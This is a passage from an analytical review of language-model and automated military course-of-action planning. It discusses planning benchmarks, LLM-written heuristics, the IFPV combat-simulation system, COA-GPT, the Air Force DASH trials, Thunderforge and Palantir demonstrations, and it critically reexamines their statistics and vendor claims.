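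The best result came from GPT-4o when it was prompted to think step by step. It solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5 per cent). Across all the language models and prompts, 89 per cent of the failed plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, which is an error that a plan checker catches.

The language models did worse when they acted one step at a time and a single illegal action ended the attempt, with the best score falling to 16 of 40. This setting was no harder in principle, because an agent could read the whole task, make a complete plan and then carry it out. Agents could also look up the current state at any time, but they did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same language model to review each action, left the share of attempts that ended in an illegal action almost unchanged, at 66 per cent with the critic and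 67 per cent without it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that a sound checker should instead test every action before it takes effect.

The language models did worst on the impossible tasks, correctly answering that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent). They called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts. A staff that gave one of these models the convoy problem with a deadline of 110 minutes would probably get back a timetable rather than a warning that no plan could meet the deadline.

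Corrêa and colleagues counted only solved tasks, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would do better at recognising impossible ones. There is some reason to expect slow progress, because recognising an impossible task requires a model to judge whether the goal can be reached. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better answers about whether an action is legal and what state it leads to, but made little difference on whether a state can ever be reached or which landmarks every plan must include. These models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

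### Difficulty of structure and difficulty of wording

A language model can fail at a problem because the problem is complex or because its wording is unfamiliar. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separated the two causes by renaming facts and actions in 40 block-stacking tasks without changing each task's structure. The study tested one older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B.

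| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With only 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall fall is large, though, and only the wording can have caused it. Qwen never declined to answer, even when every name was meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Pro's much smaller loss suggests that the effect weakens in stronger language models. For a headquarters that can run only a smaller model on its own computers, plain names such as `bridge-free` are a simple precaution.

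Structural difficulty was easy to estimate. Conventional planners have long used a rule called *h*-add, which estimates the distance to the goal under the simplifying assumption that actions never delete facts. Taking action *a* in state *s* then gives the state *s* ∪ add(*a*), where add(*a*) is the set of facts the action adds. In the convoy problem, the bridge would stay free while a convoy was crossing it. On three domains, the rule's ranking of tasks agreed closely with the true plan lengths (an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect).

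This suggests sending easy tasks to a language model and hard ones to a planner. Debnath and colleagues tried it with three other measures of difficulty: the number of objects, the number of goals, and the estimate of a neural network they had trained to predict difficulty. Dividing the tasks this way solved between 23 and 73 per cent of them, depending on the measure and the domain. After they adjusted the cut-off using 140 of Qwen's results, dividing tasks by the neural network's estimate solved 99 or 100 per cent, although the network had ranked tasks by difficulty far less accurately than *h*-add. How hard a task is for a planner is a poor guide to whether a particular language model will get it right. The planner alone had solved every task, so sending any of them to Qwen could only save time.

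### Language models that write planning programs

A language model can write a program that helps ordinary software find a plan, instead of writing the plan itself. The model writes the program once for each domain, and the software runs it on every new problem. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of program in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*.

A policy selects the next action based on the current state. For the convoys, it might send any vehicle too heavy for the bridge by the detour, then send the others across whenever the bridge is free. Ordinary software uses the domain file to list the legal actions, and the policy must select one of them. If the policy selects an illegal action or crashes, the software picks a legal one at random. The software returns a plan only if the plan reaches the goal, so every returned plan is valid under the formal model, even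 if the language model wrote the policy badly.

The method is sound but not complete. If a policy sends A and B over the bridge before dealing with C, it will miss the deadline and the method will return no plan. Another policy might keep taking actions forever without reaching the goal.

The other kind of program is a search heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. A conventional search uses these estimates to decide which state to explore next, but it can go back and try the others. A bad heuristic slows the search but doesn't make it return an invalid plan, so the method is sound. It is also complete if the number of states is finite.

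Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini Flash models write ten policies and ten heuristics for each of ten domains, then kept the ones that did best on small problems. They ran these on 900 competition problems with the same limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The policies solved 563 problems and the heuristics 397, compared with 557 for the planner LAMA. When the software chose for each domain between the policy alone and a search that used both the policy and the heuristic, it solved 630.

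The policies solved all 90 problems in six domains and none in two, so their success depended heavily on whether the language model had found a good general method. On several delivery problems, their plans cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. If a formal model set no limit on fuel or time, a plan that sent a convoy back and forth before crossing would pass every check.

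Newer language models do not always write usable programs. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers planners that work down from broad goals to detailed actions, as SIPE-2 did. With heuristics from Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the search solved 148 of 180 problems, but in five of the six domains GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no heuristic that would run. This failure is obvious because it leaves the user without a plan. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, a machine-checked proof that a generated program is correct for every problem in its domain.

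The policies and heuristics were safe to use because the legal actions came from a domain file that the language model had not written. The household robot system in *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lacks this protection because a language model writes the simulator. It writes one Python function for the preconditions of each type of action and another for its effects, and a search then looks for a plan inside that simulator. With a GPT model, TESS completed 85.1 per cent of familiar kinds of task and 71.4 per cent of tasks with unfamiliar objects. The search guarantees a correct plan only if the simulator is correct, so a limit missing from the simulator would do the same harm as one missing from a domain file.

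### What a high success rate changes

If a language model finds valid plans as often as a planner does, a headquarters needs the planner less for that job. It would still want one to prove that no plan exists or to find an optimal plan. Nobody has yet shown that language models match planners on problems with deadlines and quantities. A better language model also speeds up the loop of drafting and checking, because the checker rejects fewer drafts.

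A commander deciding on one plan can't tell from a model's success rate whether that plan will work. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing, but a language model can return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues could discard such plans only because VAL identified them.

Plans would still need checking even if language models were much more accurate. If a model produced a valid plan 99 per cent of the time, and each day's result were independent of the others, the chance of at least one invalid plan in 100 daily orders would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

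A staff could not easily find the invalid plan by reading. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 steps, too many for a tired officer to check by hand, though VAL can check them automatically. People also check software less closely when it is usually right, as CADET's users did once they came to trust it, so an automatic check may matter more as language models improve.

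## Using combat simulations to test a plan against an enemy

VAL checks a plan against rules that rarely include an enemy trying to stop it. Some designs therefore run the plan in a combat simulation, a program that moves both sides' units over time and calculates which units hit and destroy others.

### Why rules can't cover the enemy

The convoy problem has no enemy, but someone could add one to the formal model, for example by having enemy fire close the bridge at minute 60. That would test the plan against only one enemy move at one moment. An enemy with ten options at each of five points in an operation has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of moves, and few plans would succeed against all of them. CADET accounted for at most one likely enemy reaction to each friendly action.

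A simulation estimates how often the plan succeeds. Suppose the plan needs two crossings of the bridge, and enemy guns have an independent 10 per cent chance of closing it during each one. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the guns have a 30 per cent chance, that falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The plan obeys the same rules in both cases, and only the assumption about the guns has changed.

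A real battle has too many interacting events for a calculation like this, so the program simulates the battle many times with different random numbers and counts the successes.

### What 86 successes in 100 runs means

If a plan succeeds in 86 of 100 runs, its success rate over an unlimited number of runs could still be somewhat higher or lower. One standard formula for the 95 per cent interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

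(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.86, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, this is (0.879 ± 0.071) ÷ 1.038, or about 78 to 91 per cent. A rival plan that succeeded in 80 of 100 runs could easily be just as good.

With 10,000 runs and the same share of successes, the interval would shrink to about 85 to 87 per cent. But the interval covers only chance within the simulation, such as whether a particular missile hits, and not errors in the assumptions. If the guns in the convoy example really have a 30 per cent chance and the simulation uses 10 per cent, more runs will bring the estimate closer to 81 per cent, when the right answer is 49 per cent.

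Running a plan hundreds of times also requires a fast simulation. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*, reports that in late 2025 the Air Force sought simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour operation takes 8.6 seconds to simulate, and 100 runs take less than 15 minutes. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a framework for evaluating tactical courses of action, reports that simulating outcomes in or near real time is feasible, though a full evaluation was still under way.

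### How IFPV drafts and tests a plan

At Zhengzhou University, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, combined a rule checker and a combat simulation in one system. Its missions send bombers against a defended command centre, with fighters to escort them and keep the air defences busy. The system works in five steps:

1. An agent called Pathfinder proposes several routes that avoid known threats.
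2. An agent called Analyst runs a quick forward simulation of each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time.
3. A third agent uses those estimates to write a timed list of actions for all the aircraft.
4. A rule-based checker tests the list for conflicts of resources, timing and logic. If it finds any, the third agent repairs the plan and the checker tests it again.
5. A simulator runs the plan repeatedly against an opponent, and the system ranks the competing plans by their results.

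Steps 3 and 4 form the usual loop of drafting and checking, which doesn't include the simulation. Huang and colleagues suggest using the simulation's results to improve later drafts, but they define repairs only for rule violations.

The simulator, ACTS, shows how a plan can obey the rules and still fail. A weapon with range *R* hits a target at distance *d* with probability

*p* × (α + β(1 − *d*/*R*)), where α + β = 1,

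and never hits beyond *R*. With invented values of *p* = 0.8 and α = β = 0.5, the chance is 0.6 at half the range and 0.4 at the edge, so a bomber is safer on a route that only skirts the defences. When fighters attack an air-defence unit effectively, it also fires more slowly and less accurately for a while. A plan that sends the bombers in just before the fighters attack may satisfy every limit on range and ammunition and still lose the bombers.

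The opponent in the main tests is a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which Huang and colleagues trained further on battles recorded in ACTS. It predicts where the attacking aircraft will go and directs the defences accordingly. The training penalised errors about bombers and other important units more heavily.

The attackers follow their plan exactly, so the result measures the plan and not the pilots' improvisation. In this respect the test is harsher than a real operation, where a commander would adapt. The test also can't measure how well a plan helps a force adapt.

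The system ranks each plan by its success rate minus weighted penalties for losses, ammunition used, and straying from the planned path. Setting the weights means judging how many lost aircraft the target is worth, and under doctrine that judgment belongs to the commander.

### Results against the trained opponent

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attackers destroyed the command centre, for plans from IFPV and from four language models working alone.

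| Source of the plans | Easy setting | Difficult setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPV | 62.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| GLM-5 | 26.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored two leading planners on the competition tasks, failed in about half the runs here. IFPV's lead over it is 11.7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues report 100 runs in each setting, which would give that lead a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 21 points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The number of runs is uncertain too, because a rate of 50.67 per cent can't come from 100 runs (it would fit 38 successes in 75). Two of the models also did better in the difficult setting than in the easy one, so either chance played a large part or the labels don't match the real difficulty.

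### The same plans against other opponents

Huang and colleagues ran the same plans against two other opponents. One used the language model GLM-5. The other, which the paper labels "No_Brain" but doesn't define, appears to be a fixed script. These are the plans' success rates against each opponent, in per cent.

| Source and setting | Scripted opponent | GLM-5 | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
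| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easy | 58.7 | 100 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, difficult | 54.7 | 73.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, easy | 53.3 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, difficult | 65.3 | 100 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, easy | 6.7 | 66.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, difficult | 4.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |

A commander would probably approve Gemini's plans in the easy setting if shown only the 100 per cent result, but might well not if shown only the 48 per cent. The choice of opponent can also change which model looks better. In the easy setting, Qwen's plans did better than DeepSeek's against GLM-5 but far worse against the trained opponent.

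The GLM-5 results are the least reliable. The averages reported beside Gemini's 100 per cent could have come from as few as 12 runs, and those for Qwen's plans from just three. Still, 12 successes in 12 runs would give a confidence interval of about 76 to 100 per cent, well above 48 per cent. The gap between the scripted and trained opponents could be chance in any one row, but the trained opponent did better in all six rows.

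Huang and colleagues claim that their trained opponent raises the average suppression rate (the share of runs in which the plan fails) by 31.8 per cent compared with a rule-based one. In their main comparison, which also includes GLM-5's plans, the average across eight pairs of results rises only from 66.2 to 71.5 per cent, a relative increase of 8 per cent. A smaller test on seven plans gives about 39 per cent.

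They also treat a higher failure rate as evidence of a better test, but it shows only that the opponent is stronger, not more realistic. In their equations, the trained opponent receives the full state of the battle, including the attackers' positions and remaining ammunition. A real air-defence commander would know much less. The test could therefore falsely reject a plan that relies on surprise and would work in practice.

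The way the opponent is trained can reverse the ranking of plans. In the test on seven plans, Plan 3 did best (84 per cent) and Plan 1 worst (62 per cent) against an opponent with no trained model. Against one trained without the extra weight on bombers, Plan 1 did best (90 per cent) and Plan 3 worst (50 per cent). Against the final version of the opponent, both succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the second opponent. Some of these percentages may come from as few as ten runs, so part of the reversal could be chance.

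An enemy who can choose among several responses is also more dangerous than one with a single response. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in 50 invented scenarios, using simple programs instead of language models. They kept each friendly plan fixed. The friendly side won 46 of the 50 simplified battles against one enemy response, and 41 when the enemy drew eight responses and used the one with the highest quality score.

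That enemy chose the response that scored best by itself, whereas a capable enemy would look for the one that best countered the friendly plan. If each of eight responses had an independent 8 per cent chance of beating the plan, an enemy who could test them all beforehand would find a winning response about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92⁸).

Vidra and colleagues also found a fault in their own software. It stored a setting for how each scenario was framed but never used it to write the plans, so their test of whether framing mattered showed an effect of exactly zero. A staff could mistake a result like that for proof that a plan is robust.

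### Ranking seven plans

In a case study, Huang and colleagues compared three rankings of seven of IFPV's plans: one by a language model, one by human experts, and one from the simulation. The language model and the experts judged the plans without running them.

| Plan | Language model | Human experts | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
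| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the simulation is right, the language model's largest errors were on Plans 2 and 5. Plan 2 read well but took heavy losses in the simulation because the opponent predicted its path. Plan 5 avoided enemy fire better than its text suggested. The experts gave both plans the same ranks as the simulation did, and disagreed with it only about whether Plan 1 or Plan 6 was best.

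Huang and colleagues conclude that expert ranking can't fully replace simulation. But their table covers only seven plans, and it can be read at least as well as showing that the experts reached almost the same order without a simulation. Software that reproduces the experts' ranking is useful if experts are scarce or short of time. However, the experts' agreement with the simulation doesn't show that either would be right about a real battle.

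Plan 7 came last in the ranking, with the comment that it failed under concentrated fire. But in the earlier test of seven plans, a Plan 7 had the highest success rate against the trained opponent, 73.3 per cent. These results conflict unless the two tests number their plans differently, which is possible.

### Where IFPV's improvement comes from

The headline claim for IFPV is that it raises mission success from 72 to 86 per cent, a relative improvement of 19.4 per cent over a single language model that writes the plan in one step. Average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. Both results come from runs against the scripted opponent, and there is no one-step result against the trained opponent.

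To see which parts mattered, Huang and colleagues removed the three agents one at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86% |
| Without Analyst | 77% |
| Without the plan-writing agent | 73% |
| One language model, one step | 72% |
| Without Pathfinder | 65% |

Pathfinder seems to matter most. With 100 runs each, the difference between the full system and the version without Analyst could be chance.

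Huang and colleagues report no version that keeps the three agents but removes the rule-based checker and its repair loop, so the checker might account for most of the 14-point gain or almost none of it. They also don't report how many drafts the checker rejected, or how many of those the repair loop fixed. How much the checker helps is the most important missing result for anyone deciding whether to add one to a language model.

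The simulated world is also small. ACTS is two-dimensional, and a battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. That is long enough for an exchange of missiles but too short for fuel, resupply and fatigue to matter much, and these can decide an operation that lasts days. Huang and colleagues list a third dimension, more complex terrain and the detection of deception as future work.

### Language models linked to AFSIM

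Armed forces already have much more detailed simulations, such as the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which the US military commonly uses to model weapons and battles. Setting up a scenario in AFSIM often takes a team of specialists a month or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025).

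The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is trying to shorten that work with a system called GenWar Sim. Players describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and the system translates them into an executable simulation (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). AFSIM then calculates the outcome. According to APL's *GenWar Sim* page, even novice users can explore many courses of action this way.

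Because the language model only translates, it can't declare a victory itself. Breaking Defense adds that AFSIM will reject nonsensical inputs, and an APL manager gives the example of landing 16 aircraft on the moon. But sending the 16 aircraft to the wrong airfield is physically possible, so this check wouldn't catch that mistake. The staff would get an accurate simulation of a plan they didn't intend, just as a planner can solve a PDDL file that misstates the task.

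GenWar can also supply the enemy. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a test scenario with two friendly players and one enemy, each of which could be a person or a language model. The team had shown it could get a new scenario running in less than two weeks. One team member imagines a language model war-gaming thousands of variations of a plan, where a staff would manage a few. But if the same language model plays the enemy every time, a pattern across those games may reflect that model's tendencies more than a real opponent's behavior. APL's accounts don't report how accurately the system translates players' intentions or how well its model opponents imitate real ones.

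The U.S. Air Force's WarMatrix has a similar design. The *WarMatrix* slides list natural-language commands, physics-based feasibility checks, and outcomes from AFSIM. They claim the system cut development time for wargames and operation plans by 70 to 80 per cent. *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes the system's first use, in a two-week game that ended in March 2026. More than 150 people played over six moves, each covering 24 hours. Neither document gives any measure of how accurate the simulated outcomes were.

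A staff can't quickly repeat a simulation on this scale after every change to a plan. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a Naval War College game with over 700 participants. Its simulation tools helped to decide only whether forces could find and track some of the ships, yet the simulation and AI tools together needed much more computing, space and expert staff. The AI tools, which helped to analyse the game, could also be poor at identifying which of the players' decisions mattered.

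The enemy is the hardest part to model. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the service didn't really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes him as saying that adversaries may think differently from Americans. Niewood hopes AI personas of commanders and operators will help, and plans to use the same tools to explore courses of action for both sides. If one language model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same threat in both roles, and the plan could then succeed in every simulated run.

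## What military systems and trials have shown

IFPV's developers described their rule checker in enough detail to show where it enters the process. Other military systems are harder to judge because their developers seldom say whether any program rejects a plan that breaks a limit, though they usually mention a language model and often a simulation. Most of the figures they publish are about speed.

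### COA-GPT from the computer game to Fort Irwin

COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, has the fullest public account of any US military system of this kind. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on GPT-4 Turbo and also tried a version that could read a map image. The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units with their positions, and the prompt adds a few lines of doctrine. Within seconds, the language model returns courses of action, each with a name, a short description and one command for every friendly unit. The command is either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. The user picks a plan, asks for changes in ordinary English and approves the result.

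Conventional software is used only after that, to turn the commands into instructions for StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game adapted to represent Army units, which plays out the battle. The design has no step that tests a plan before the user approves it. GPT-4 Turbo is instead prompted to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable (four of doctrine's five tests), but a language model can write such an explanation just as fluently for a bad plan.

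The prompt defines the fifth test, completeness, as having a command for every friendly unit. A few lines of code could have checked this, and also whether each command goes to the right unit. In the prompt's own sample answer, the entry for an aviation unit mistakenly contains a command with the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit.

In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or sent back across a bridge. The score, as Goecks and Waytowich describe it, gave no points for seizing the objective. The enemy held fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The mission had no deadline, fuel limit or load limit, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo's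 plans would have met such limits.

Without any human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than programs that had learned the same scenario by trial and error, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who controlled the units throughout the battle with a mouse and keyboard. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because its units followed their first command for the whole battle, while the other methods could issue new ones.

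The feedback rounds are hard to interpret because every plan received the same two prepared instructions. The second told COA-GPT to send only the scout to one bridge and to split the remaining ground forces into two groups to advance on the enemy's artillery. Someone who knew the scenario had worked out those tactics, so the higher scores show that the language model could follow instructions, but not that it could find a better plan. Kambhampati and colleagues wanted to keep people out of the loop to avoid this Clever Hans problem.

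The sample is also small. Each version produced five plans, and the game ran each one ten times, for 50 results per version. But the game is mostly deterministic, and Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in the results to differences between the plans, so the sample size is in effect five per version.

The laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. Leaders could now show what they intended by drawing on a shared map, and researchers could swap components without rebuilding the system. Swappable components would make it easy to add a checker, but the announcement doesn't mention one, name the current language model or give any results. It claims that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, which the 2024 version could already do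 for a plan of 16 commands.

### The Nellis trial

The most quoted figures in this field come from an Air Force trial in September 2025, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. Six companies and one in-house team brought software tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The trial took place in downtown Las Vegas, at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, though writers often place it at Nellis Air Force Base.

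The problems included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to new bases. The machines produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the trial, also described the machines as up to 90 per cent faster, but going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 per cent of the time. The two figures may refer to different tools or tasks.

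It isn't clear that a language model wrote any of the winning plans. Henley mentions language models only when discussing hallucinations, the false statements that such models sometimes produce. Ohlund said he saw none during the trial, and that his team remained careful about language models that may not know military jargon. Neither remark shows what software the 97 per cent tool used. Ohlund also said that the machines took account of fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, but conventional planners and schedulers do this too. CADET did much of it long before language models could draft plans. The best tool could have been a language model, an optimization program or a combination of the two, so the result isn't evidence for any one design.

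The rating is also hard to interpret. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from machines. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes the standard as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. If that is right, a program could have done much of the judging, but nobody has said that one did.

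Neither account gives the number of plans or the scores of the other tools. When several tools are tested, the one with the top score would probably score lower in a repeat, because chance helps decide which tool comes first. Suppose seven tools each had a true success rate of 90 per cent and each wrote 30 plans. The chance that at least one would get 29 or more right, a score of about 97 per cent, is roughly 76 per cent. This can't explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but a buyer would want to know how the typical tool did.

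### The prepared data and the unprepared people

Both sides started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. For the 97 per cent tool, the company's developers had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the computer did best with a lot of human preparation.

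That preparation is close to the translation step that caused so much trouble in the general research. At DASH 3, people did much of this work for the best tool before timing began, so its score measures how well it planned from clean data, not from an order and a set of slides. The Air Force hasn't published how long the preparation took. If three developers each spent two eight-hour days on it, saving 18 minutes per problem would make up for that time after about 160 problems (3 × 16 × 60 ÷ 18). For one developer, it would take about 53.

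The performance data on missiles and jammers could be reused for later missions, but descriptions of the commander's intent and the situation would have to be prepared again each time.

The organizers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that crossed several services' areas of expertise. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Their score of 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on a familiar task.

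Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the team's framework for producing an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", meaning a good starting point. Her figure isn't a measured success rate, so it doesn't contradict the 97 per cent.

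### Unworkable plans in the earlier sprint

The Air Force's previous sprint, DASH 2, shows more clearly what kind of error machine plans contain. The task was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, said the machines produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the machines' speed at 400 times that of people. But Claude added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

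In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, where the sensor can't detect it. This is a missing precondition, like the missing weight limit on the bridge. A checker would catch the error if its formal model included the weapon's sensor type, the weather over the target and a rule connecting them. The general blamed the two-week development period, which left too little time to build in "checks and balances", though he didn't specify what those would have been.

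The Air Force's own account of DASH 2, published by Air University, is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true if the human plans had faults too. The Air Force account also reports that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. One fault therefore accounted for at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. A checker could have removed all of these, but only if someone had already found the fault and written a rule for it.

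Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 per problem would be invalid. No staff could find these by reading in the time the machine had saved, so automatic checks are almost necessary at this volume.

The 97 per cent score in DASH 3 doesn't show that anyone had fixed the weather fault from the earlier sprint. Henley reports that the simulation didn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools could react to such an announcement without knowing which sensors work through cloud.

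### Thunderforge and its simulations

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to use language models for planning at its large regional headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) says the system consists of Scale's AI agents, Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the arms company Anduril. Defense One (2025) adds that Lattice combines data from drones and other sensors, and that the contract's value is undisclosed. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

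According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". If the agents use the simulation's results to write new drafts, this is a loop that IFPV's developers suggested but didn't define. The announcement doesn't include the name of the simulation or the grounds on which the system would reject a plan. An agent could run a physics-based program such as AFSIM, or it could be a language model describing how a battle might go, but only the physics-based program would test the plan with software separate from the model that wrote it.

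In January 2026, Scale still described the larger simulation runs as plans. Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight" to test assumptions and validate courses of action. They don't name the simulation program or report any runs.

Scale AI calls its agents reliable. Its page *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* explains reliability in terms of testing and benchmarking its AI, watching for manipulation, bias and drift, citing data sources and keeping people involved. These measures could reduce errors, but none is the same as testing every plan against stated limits of time, weight and fuel, so calling the agents reliable doesn't mean they include a plan checker.

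The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which its headquarters faces a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) appeared just beforehand, so it describes the intended use but not the results. Such an exercise could have provided a useful comparison, because staffs record their plans and the faults they find in them.

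### The claim of 36 per cent faster mission analysis

Teams using Thunderforge reportedly completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work as good as that of control groups or better. The figure appears in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary dated 6 October, which attributes it to a Breaking Defense report on "independent testing by a leading defense research organization". The summary also describes a new eBook by Scale AI.

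Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising the eBook, gives the 36 per cent figure without saying who did the testing, and so does Scale's national security page. No published report supports the figure either, so it is a vendor claim. If the control groups existed and did the same work without the software, the study may be better than most in this field, but its methods would have to be public for anyone to judge.

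The sponsored page also makes a broader claim than the news summary, applying the 36 per cent figure to "strategic and operational planning time" as a whole rather than to mission analysis, which is one step of planning. If mission analysis took a quarter of a staff's planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent would shorten the whole process by only 9 per cent (0.25 × 0.36). The phrase "36 per cent faster" could mean either 36 per cent less time or 36 per cent more work per hour, which would cut the time by about 26 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.36).

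The wording on quality matters more for this subject because a team's written analysis could get a high grade for quality and still contain one wrong bridge limit. The testers would have had to compare each extracted fact with the source to find such errors, and the summary doesn't indicate whether they did.

### Palantir's demonstrations

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, has shown how a chatbot could fit into military software but has not published measurements. Slashdot's *Palantir Demos AI To Fight Wars* describes an early pitch video for the company's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), in which an operator in eastern Europe receives an alert about enemy forces. The operator uses a chat window to order drone reconnaissance, ask for several plans of attack and arrange to jam enemy communications.

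Later demonstrations follow much the same sequence with a newer language model, Anthropic's Claude. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, describes one of them. The chatbot suggests, based on patterns of equipment, that the enemy may be an armoured battalion, then offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team as possible responses. After a commander chooses one, the system generates routes for the troops and assigns jamming equipment.

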